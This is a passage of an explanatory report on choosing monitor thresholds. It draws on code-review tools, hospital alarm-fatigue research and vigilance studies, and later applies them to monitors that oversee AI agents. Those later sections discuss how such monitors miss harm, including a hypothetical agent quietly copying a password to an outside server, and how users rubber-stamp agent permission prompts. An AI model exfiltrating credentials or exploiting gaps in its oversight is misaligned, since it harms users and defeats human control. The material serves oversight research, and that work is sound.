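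Moderately bad luck in early reviews can make a monitor permanently stop flagging commands it should flag. Suppose the example monitor flags a new kind of command, and 30% of those commands are bad, just above the p* of 25%. If reviewers check the first ten, there is a 38% chance that they find two or fewer bad ones. A greedy monitor would then estimate the probability at 20% or less and never flag that kind again. If the true figure were 20% and the first estimate too high, the monitor would keep flagging, and further reviews would correct the estimate.

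The remedy is to send reviewers some items that the model would pass. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes a method from Helmbold and colleagues that checks such an item with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of items checked. This probability is 10% after 100 checks without a mistake, and 2% after 10,000 checks with three mistakes. Checks therefore become rarer as their number grows, but more frequent again if they find misses. These random checks can also provide an estimate of recall.

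Brantley and colleagues used the method in a system that labels words in text. A simple rule suggests each label, and a small classifier predicts whether a human expert would disagree. The expert is consulted only if the classifier predicts disagreement, so without random checks, the disagreements it failed to predict would never be found. With random checks, most of the classifier's errors become unnecessary questions to the expert, which take time but do not corrupt the training data.

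When bad items are rare, random checks take a lot of work to find each miss. Checking 1% of what the example monitor passes would double the reviewers' workload and turn up a miss about once every three days. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of spam filtering in which the random method did worse than a simple greedy learner. They propose choosing which items to check by adding a margin to each item's score. The margin is larger the less the item resembles those already labeled. The learner therefore flags an unfamiliar item even if its score alone is somewhat below the cutoff, and stops doing so once enough similar items have been labeled. In their tests on standard datasets, this method worked better than the common alternatives.

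### Tricorder at Google

Software companies were adjusting automated checkers to reviewers' responses well before language models. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, described Google's platform for this in 2015. Tricorder runs about 30 analysers, programs that look for particular faults in code, and posts their findings as comments during code review. A reader can click "Not useful", ask the author to fix the problem, or apply a suggested fix. Each analyser has a not-useful rate:

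not-useful clicks / (not-useful clicks + please-fix clicks + apply-fix clicks)

An analyser goes on probation if its rate reaches 10%, and its author then has to show progress. If the rate exceeds 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the analyser off immediately. The rate across all analysers was typically about 5%.

The rule reflects the developers' view of a false alarm. Sadowski and colleagues call any report that a user chooses not to act on an "effective false positive", even if the report is correct. A follow-up article, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), says that Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies.

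Neither the rate nor the limit reflects bugs that an analyser fails to report. An author can therefore get off probation by deleting the checks that attract complaints, even if those checks would also have caught real bugs. Several times, the team disabled an analyser while its author removed or revised noisy checks. The limit also requires the same precision for trivial and serious faults. As the previous section showed, requiring 90% of the example monitor's flags to be correct would cut its recall to 36%. Google reduces this risk by accepting only analysers that warn of problems that could have a significant impact.

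Some of the dismissed warnings were correct. One analyser warned when code passed too many arguments to a certain text-formatting function. About once a week, someone clicked "Not useful" and reported that the analyser had miscounted. The warning was correct every time, because the function ignored some of the placeholders the developer had used. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. A model retrained on those clicks would have learned to stop reporting a real bug.

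### Tuning AI reviewers on accepted and dismissed comments

AI code reviewers now learn from similar signals. Uber uses developers' feedback to adjust its reviewer's confidence thresholds, prompts and filters, and aims to keep the share of useful comments above 75%. Atlassian trained a filter on more than 50,000 of its reviewer's own comments, so the training data cannot include problems the reviewer never commented on. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* lists the main signals from live use as thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers resolve an issue before merging. GitHub says that "silence is better than noise", and its reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews.

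There is a good case for this feedback. Reviewers have to judge the flags anyway, so the labels take almost no extra work. They come from real work and reflect priorities that nobody has written down, such as how much a team cares about style. They also quickly correct a monitor that flags too much. The example monitor trained on balanced data flagged about 1,370 items a day. Estimating the base rate from a single round of reviews would bring that down to about 100 and put recall at 63%, almost exactly the right level given how bad misses and false alarms are, though further rounds would take recall too low.

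Greptile's AI code reviewer left up to ten comments on a change, and developers began to ignore them all. Prompts that reduced trivial comments also reduced critical ones, and the model's own severity ratings were almost random. The company then built a filter based on developers' feedback. It blocks a new comment that closely resembles at least three the same team has downvoted, unless the comment also resembles three the team liked. Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers acted on rose from 19% to more than 55%.

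Readers cannot tell from that share how many useful comments the filter removed. Before the change, 19 out of 100 comments were useful. The share would rise to 55% if the filter removed 65 useless comments and no useful ones, but also if it removed 73 useless comments and half of the useful ones.

Bugbot is an AI code reviewer made by Cursor, which also makes an AI code editor. According to Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, the share of reported bugs that developers fixed before merging rose from 52% in July 2025 to over 70% in January 2026. Reported bugs per review also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7, so the number fixed per review more than doubled. A higher threshold alone would have reduced the number of reports, so Bugbot must have become better at finding bugs. A redesigned version flagged too little until Cursor's engineers told it to err on the side of reporting. The engineers could test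 changes on a benchmark of real code in which people had marked the bugs, so they did not depend on developers' responses alone.

### What a dismissal means

Developers' responses are poor labels for whether a flag was correct. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* treats the 48% of findings that developers left unfixed at launch as false positives. Greptile's own count suggests otherwise, since only 2% of its early comments were wrong, while 79% were true but of no interest to the developer. Similarly, when Google engineers spent a week in 2009 reviewing warnings from a bug-finding tool, they filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. The reactions and code changes that OpenAI counts for its code reviewer have the same weakness.

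Acceptance is also an uncertain label. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are different events. A monitor trained on closed discussions may learn to predict which comments people tend to close rather than which faults they repair.

A dismissal that means "true but unimportant" should lower C_saved for that type of finding. If it is recorded as "benign", it instead lowers the estimated probability that such items are bad, and the monitor may become less willing to flag similar items that matter. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let developers choose between "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect" when they close a comment from its reviewer, which separates the two meanings.

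Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks* describes another safeguard. The reviewer stops making a type of comment once a team has ignored it three times, but it never suppresses comments about certain serious problems, such as security vulnerabilities and memory leaks. Without that exception, a type of comment that developers act on half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of being suppressed after its first three appearances. The exception works only if the reviewer recognises that a problem is serious.

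None of these measures adds labels for misses. Bugbot's one source of such labels is comments in which human reviewers point out problems it did not report. Since April 2026, it has used these comments, along with downvotes and developers' replies, to draw up new rules for each code repository. The comments provide labels for misses only as long as people still read the code that Bugbot passes, and they leave out any bug that those people also miss.

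## What hospital alarms show about false alarms and missed events

Hospitals have used automatic monitors for more than half a century, and nurses have had to decide which alarms to answer. Some studies measure how nurses respond when most alarms need no action, and others measure what happens to patients when a hospital makes its alarms harder to trigger. Hospitals can often find out when a monitor has missed an event, because a patient who gets worse usually shows signs of it.

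### Limits, delays and default settings

A bedside monitor continuously measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a measurement stays beyond a limit for longer than a set delay. Separate software looks for abnormal heart rhythms. Each hospital unit has default settings, which apply to every patient until somebody changes them.

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) lists the default alarm settings of one intensive care unit. Its monitors sounded when the heart rate rose above 120 beats a minute or fell below 50. The low-oxygen alarm had a limit of 88% and a delay of 15 seconds, compared with 90% and 10 seconds two years earlier.

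Small changes to these settings have large effects. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to project how many low-oxygen alarms each combination of settings would produce.

| Low-oxygen alarms per patient per day | Limit 81% | Limit 85% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| Delay of 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
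| Delay of 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Alarm limits should rarely miss an emergency, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill, while a needless alarm means a short walk for a nurse. If answering a real emergency were worth 1,000 times as much as avoiding a needless trip, p* would be about 0.1%, so the monitor should sound even if only one in a thousand such readings signals an emergency. Makers probably have another reason to be cautious, because a family may blame the device for a missed arrest, while the hospital pays for the nurse's time.

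This calculation treats each alarm separately. If needless alarms also make nurses slower to answer real ones, each needless alarm does additional harm, and the cutoff should be higher by an amount that depends on how strong this effect is.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on all 2,558,760 alarms recorded from 461 patients in five adult ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

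Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using the recorded heart signals and, where necessary, blood pressure and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, set off 45% of the judged alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

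Default settings caused many needless alarms. The manufacturer had set the upper heart-rate limit at 150, and the hospital had lowered it to 130. Nobody adjusted the settings for one patient with a lasting rhythm disorder, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135. The patient set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms in six days, and another 15,296 for the rhythm disorder itself, which the staff already knew about.

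An alarm can be correct and still need no response. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the duration at which guidelines recommend treatment. Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, which are correct and need a response.

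Some alarms stay in use after the reason for them is gone. Early monitors warned of extra heartbeats because doctors believed that these led to fatal rhythms and treated them with drugs. In 1989, a clinical trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Detecting extra beats no longer had much value, but 24 years later they still triggered 854,901 alarms in the month that Drew and colleagues studied. The hospital had set these alarms to make no sound.

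Drew and colleagues judged only alarms that the monitors had raised, so their figures do not show how many events the monitors missed.

### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff respond slowly or not at all to alarms after many that needed no action. The usual explanation is desensitisation, in which staff pay less attention to alarms after each needless one, but slow responses could have other causes. The international standard for medical alarms includes desensitisation in its definition of alarm fatigue, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025).

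The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits most American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. In 36 cases, somebody had inappropriately turned an alarm off. Other cases involved missing alarms, unsuitable settings or alarms that staff could not hear. The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. But hospitals reported most of these events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using them to estimate how often such events occur.

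Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for the effect directly in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, only 12.9% were actionable in the ICU and 1% on the general ward. The researchers timed responses to 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

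| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | ICU: half answered within | ICU: 75% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 75% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In the ICU, fast and slow responses alike took longer after more needless alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, and the difference came from the slowest responses. The groups with the most needless alarms are small, with 27 alarms in the ICU and 58 on the ward, and neither differed significantly from the middle group in the researchers' statistical model.

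The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may also have more to do. Since so few alarms needed action, the timings mostly show nurses taking longer to reach patients who did not need help, and don't show whether nurses were also slower in real emergencies.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), by Paine, Goel and colleagues, found only one other study that compared alarm exposure with response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the rest, but the number of false alarms had no detectable association with response time. This fits better with nurses being slowed by their total workload than by learned distrust of the alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to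 alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that in later research by Bonafide's group, response times also varied with staffing, hours worked and the severity of the child's condition.

### Nurses' reasons for staying away

*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, but this figure covers only 45 alarms that nurses noticed from outside a patient's room. They went to the room for 15 of these alarms and not for the other 30.

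Observers followed nine nurses for a total of 61.3 patient-hours and asked them to think aloud. Nurses who stayed away usually said that the alarm had been very short, that a colleague or parent was with the child, or that they had just checked the child and expected nothing to be wrong. Nurses intervened medically in only 14 of the 207 recorded responses, which included responses to alarms in the room.

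These reasons make sense given the figures from Bonafide and colleagues. If 1% of ward alarms need action, a nurse who knows nothing else about an alarm should give it a 1% chance of needing action. That chance is even lower if someone has recently checked the patient or a colleague is in the room. A nurse who doesn't go to the room may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly, not failing to pay attention. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a survey of 56 nurses caring for newborns, only 23% said they went straight to the room for a critical alarm. Nurses typically looked at their handheld device first and considered what else they knew about the infant.

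But the think-aloud method over-represents reasoned decisions, because observers counted an alarm only if the nurse mentioned it. They could not record alarms that a nurse had stopped noticing. During the periods with complete data, the monitors logged 483 alarms and the observers recorded 175 responses. Nobody knows why the rest went unmentioned. Nurses were probably out of earshot of some, and may have become desensitised to others. No child went to intensive care during the observations, so the study also cannot show whether the nurses' judgements were safe.

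Interviews published in 2025 provide some evidence of desensitisation. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an ICU nurse compares it to building up a tolerance, so that "your threshold for alarms increases". Another describes silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient, who had been there for days. The first nurse also recalls a patient whose blood pressure dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Somebody had silenced the alarm, and staff found the problem late.

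Both processes could occur in the same nurse. A nurse who hears many needless alarms learns, correctly, that an alarm means little. The harm comes when the nurse applies that lesson to an unusual alarm or stops noticing alarms altogether.

### Fewer alarms without faster responses

Removing needless alarms does not always make staff respond faster. In the 20-bed adult ICU at Harlem Hospital in New York, a task force changed the default settings on heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators, and told staff that the remaining alarms were more urgent. Alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, according to MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (2017). After one month, staff answered 60% of alarms within 60 seconds, but after four months they answered only 12% that quickly.

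Afua Kunadu, who presented the results, suggested that staff had learned that alarms seldom matter and might need years to unlearn it. That could explain why responses failed to improve, but not why they got so much worse between the first month and the fourth. The training sessions may have had a brief effect that wore off. The measurements may also be unreliable. Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017) notes that the team collected data in 20-minute observation periods. At 1.3 alarms per patient per hour, a 20-minute observation of all 20 beds would catch only about nine alarms.

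Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a 2020 study with better results at a children's hospital, where alarm notifications fell by 68%, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Nurses were more satisfied, and the summary mentions faster, more appropriate responses but gives no response times. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

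Nurses' opinions are weak evidence that staff respond to alarms faster. Ruppel and colleagues tested software that prompts nurses to adjust a patient's limits after repeated alarms. The software reduced the number of alarms it covered by only 4.7%, yet significantly fewer nurses afterwards reported that somebody had ignored an important alarm.

The simple account of desensitisation therefore has real but limited support. Nurses probably do learn to respond more slowly when many alarms are needless, and Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people quickly began to ignore unreliable warnings. But nurses also respond slowly because they are busy or because they soundly judge that an alarm can wait, and the Harlem project gives a reason to doubt that they quickly speed up once there are fewer alarms. A hospital that raises its alarm threshold can expect to save its nurses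 some interruptions, but it still has to measure whether they respond faster.

Recent reviews mostly repeat the simple account. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) describes "conditioned inattention", in which staff come to assume that any given alarm is harmless. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Surveys like this show the behaviour is common, but they cannot distinguish careless silencing from the kind of decision the paediatric nurses explained.

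### What wider limits miss

In *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) studied the opposite error by randomly assigning 647 patients recovering from surgery to a low-oxygen alarm limit of either 90% or 85%.

| | Limit 90% | Limit 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 320 | 327 |
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
| Share of alarms that were false | 33% | 28% |
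| Patients at or below 90% oxygen for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients with more severe low oxygen (85% or below) | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit removed about 220 false alarms, but also about 390 alarms for oxygen levels that really were below 90%. More patients then spent time with low oxygen, presumably because staff came to help them later. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the studies of response time. The result also shows that staff in that recovery room were acting on alarms, even though a third were false.

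Delaying alarms can reduce their number with less harm than lowering the limit. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that waiting 15 seconds before sounding an alarm at the 90% limit would have removed 60% of the alarms, as many as lowering the limit did. In *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (1998), they compared the two methods on recordings from 200 patients. Lowering the limit to 85% and adding an 18-second delay at the old limit each cut alarms by 82%, but the delay removed more false alarms. Patient movement and loose sensors tend to cause brief false readings, so a reading's duration is additional evidence of whether it is accurate. In signal detection terms, a delay can improve discrimination, while a lower limit only moves the criterion.

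A delay also postpones correct alarms. Drew and colleagues considered sounding the alarm for ventricular tachycardia only after it had lasted a set time. Waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms for this condition, nearly all of them for episodes too brief to treat. But they rejected a 30-second wait as too extreme, because all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening.

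Other hospitals have widened limits or added delays without recording more harm. Paine and colleagues describe one programme that did both, along with monitoring every patient, and had fewer emergency rescues and ICU transfers afterwards. Another programme reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. The children's hospital in Philips' summary had no change in emergency calls or ICU transfers. But these programmes changed several things at once, and such events are rare enough that a small increase could go undetected.

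Estimates from past recordings have a different weakness. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calculates that moving the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and adding a 10-second delay might remove up to 55% of low-oxygen alarms. But the data do not show which of the patients who set off those alarms would have recovered without help and which would have got worse.

*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* compares alarms with actual complications in surgical patients. Its score combines several vital signs. With a cutoff of 3, the system raised two alarms per patient per day, gave early warning of 12 of 15 complications and eventually detected all 15. With a cutoff of 5, it raised 1.2 alarms per patient per day, gave early warning of 10 complications and missed one altogether. The share of alarms that were false fell only from 85% to 83%, so staff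 would hardly have noticed that the alarms were more accurate.

Better use of the evidence can avoid some of this loss. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* describes simulated alarm strategies for 39 surgical patients. The original fixed settings gave early warning of 39% of complications, with 0.49 alarms per patient per day. Combining adjustments for individual patients and circumstances raised the share of complications with early warning to 61%, with 0.59 alarms per patient per day.

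### A sepsis alert with too many alarms and too many misses

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The hospital chooses the score at which the model raises an alert.

Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2021 test by Wong and colleagues of a sepsis-prediction model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It still missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, a recall of 33%. With a false-positive rate of 17%, this gives a d′ of about 0.5, which means the model was very poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

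Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. The low threshold explains part of the alert load, but a higher one would have missed more cases. If the model of two equal curves holds, halving the alerts would have cut recall to about 19%, and catching 80% of sepsis cases would have required alerts for nearly two thirds of all patients.

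Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. Precision was still low and the alert load high, as expected for an uncommon condition.

The results also depend on whether each hospital stay or each prediction counts as one item, because the model recalculates a patient's risk throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the model's second version both ways, using an alert cutoff of 25. When each stay counted once, the area under the curve was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%. When each prediction counted separately, the area was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts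 for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score raises a new alert.

### From patients to AI agents

The same choice of unit arises when a monitor watches an AI agent. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so even a small false-positive rate per action can lead to interruptions in a large share of tasks. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a task with 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. Users of coding agents also receive many approval requests, and the hospital studies raise the question of how these users decide which requests to examine.

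Alarm delays are harder to transfer to oversight models. They work in hospitals because most dangerous changes last longer than false readings, and because a patient can usually wait 15 seconds. An agent can delete a database with one command, so further evidence may come too late. But unlike a bedside monitor, a monitor that blocks actions can hold the command until a person has checked it.

Nurses can also check an alarm against independent evidence by looking at the patient, asking a parent or taking the pulse by hand. A reviewer of an AI agent's work may have only the agent's record and the monitor's comment, and may need an hour to learn whether the comment is right. Ignoring a flag because the context is reassuring is therefore riskier for the reviewer than for a nurse, especially if the agent supplied the context.

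The largest difference is what happens after a miss. A patient whose first alarm goes unanswered usually remains connected to the monitor and sets off more alarms while getting worse. The Joint Commission describes a 2010 case in which staff missed alarms for a man's rising heart rate and falling oxygen but responded an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He died, and investigators were able to trace the missed alarms. Hospitals do not discover every failure, and some of their computer alerts have stopped firing without anyone noticing. But arrests and deaths at least leave records that researchers can compare with the alarms.

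An agent that copies a password to an outside server may finish its task normally and do nothing else suspicious. If the monitor misses the copying, there is no second alarm and no visible harm until somebody uses the password, and even then nobody might connect the harm to the copying. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman could compare their two alarm limits because the sensors recorded every patient's oxygen level whether or not an alarm sounded. To compare two thresholds for an AI monitor in the same way, somebody would have to find out whether the actions it didn't flag at either threshold were harmful.

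## How reviewers' own thresholds shift, and what the whole system catches

A reviewer who checks a monitor's flags is a second detector, with a d′ and a criterion of their own. The system stops a bad item only if both detectors catch it, so

system recall = monitor recall × reviewer recall

Reviewer recall is the share of correctly flagged items that the reviewer confirms. At its stricter threshold, the example monitor flags about 100 items a day, including 63 of the 100 bad ones. If reviewers confirm 90% of those 63, the system's recall is 57%. An agent that asks its user to approve every command works like a monitor that flags everything, so the system's recall equals the user's.

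The monitor's threshold also affects how often reviewers see bad items, because the base rate of bad items among those flagged is the monitor's precision. For the example monitor, precision ranges from 62% at the stricter threshold to 7% after training on balanced data. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such differences by asking them to search for common and rare targets.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

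In a typical experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the result that started this line of research. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs partly because people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and partly because they want more evidence before they report one.

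*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1% to 30% of images had a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. People's criterion was stricter when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations of the participants' scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is not the change in c itself. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Rarity therefore seems to move people's threshold without making them worse at telling targets from other things.

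The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported larger shifts than large ones. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the shift is much more certain, since they calculate that almost any future study should find a stricter criterion for rare targets. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport security officers, did not differ significantly from novices.

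When targets are rare, a stricter criterion is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad. If d′ stayed constant in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that the criterion moved by 0.95. To minimise total errors, it should have moved by 4.6 divided by d′, according to the formula for the best criterion. That is more than 0.95 for anyone with a d′ below 4.8, so people probably adjusted too little to minimise their total errors. The low-prevalence effect is harmful in baggage screening and cancer screening because a miss there is far worse than a false alarm.

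Reviewers may also miss a kind of target more often when it is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of a target's frequency. Reviewers may therefore miss a rare kind of failure even when the monitor has high precision. If most correct flags concern minor bugs, for example, a reviewer may overlook one about a stolen password.

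### Feedback can reverse the shift

People sometimes become more willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Participants also judged neutral faces to be threatening more often when threatening faces became rare, and rejected ambiguous research proposals more often when unethical ones became rare. The shift in the dot experiment persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent or paid them for consistency.

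Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the shift depends on whether people learn if their answers were right (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). They repeated the dot experiment with 51 participants, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants' criterion became stricter when they received feedback after every answer and looser when they received none. Their d′ hardly changed in either case.

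Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can only monitor their own answers, so they notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback can monitor their errors instead. When targets are rare, most of their errors are false alarms, so they say "yes" less.

The meta-analysis supports part of this account. Feedback after every answer increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by about 0.97 standard deviations, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Summaries given after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but only six comparisons, all from one publication, tested them.

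The looser criterion is harder to reproduce in professional tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became stricter with feedback, the professionals less so, and neither shifted much without it. Novices who had just seen rare targets with feedback also stayed strict throughout the next 120 cells, even though half of those were abnormal and the feedback had stopped. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, found a similar carry-over.

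Reviewers of AI systems seldom get reliable feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake IDs, points out that a screener would be unnecessary if somebody already knew the right answer. The low-prevalence effect can occur even without feedback, because people who know that targets are rare can become stricter about what they flag. Users who approve an agent's commands know that nearly all of them are routine.

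The feedback users do get is also one-sided. They soon see the agent stall after they reject a harmless command, but they may never find out that they approved a harmful one. If they adjust to the errors they notice, they should become more reluctant to reject commands.

Telling people about their misses can shift the criterion the other way. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change significantly. Falsely telling people that they were doing better than average had no detectable effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* is about planted cases with known answers, which can supply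 truthful feedback about misses.

### Testers who approved a dangerous command

To compare its Claude Code monitor with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

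Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The monitor's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different testers, who may have differed in other ways.

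Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for the monitor, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, although they would also have more work to distract them.

Routine approval seems to be common outside the study too. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do examine some requests. Most permission prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

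Many testers were probably approving prompts without examining them, since a strict criterion alone would not explain such a low catch rate. Anthropic did not publish how often testers rejected harmless commands, so their d′ is unknown. If they rejected 3% of them, as users do with prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and the same false-positive rate would have caught 87% of the dangerous commands.

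People do better when they know that they are looking for threats. In a browser game by the website scalex.dev, players have one minute to approve or deny an AI agent's commands, some of which are malicious. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 409,000 decisions. Missing a third of threats is still far better than missing 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. The comparison is rough, because the players chose to take part and the game was under time pressure. Even so, two thirds of players approved the most commonly missed command, although the malicious script that it ran was visible on the screen, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*

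Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose their own mode, however, and may have used the two modes for different work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

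### Stricter face recognition leaves reviewers harder errors

Changing the first detector's threshold also changes how difficult the reviewer's cases are. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with face recognition, where software declares a match when two photos are similar enough. A stricter setting requires more similarity, so the wrong matches that remain are pairs of people who look very alike.

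The researchers took wrong matches from four commercial systems and sorted them by the strictest setting that would still have accepted them. They showed 12 pairs of photos to each of 801 people with no training in comparing faces. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person.

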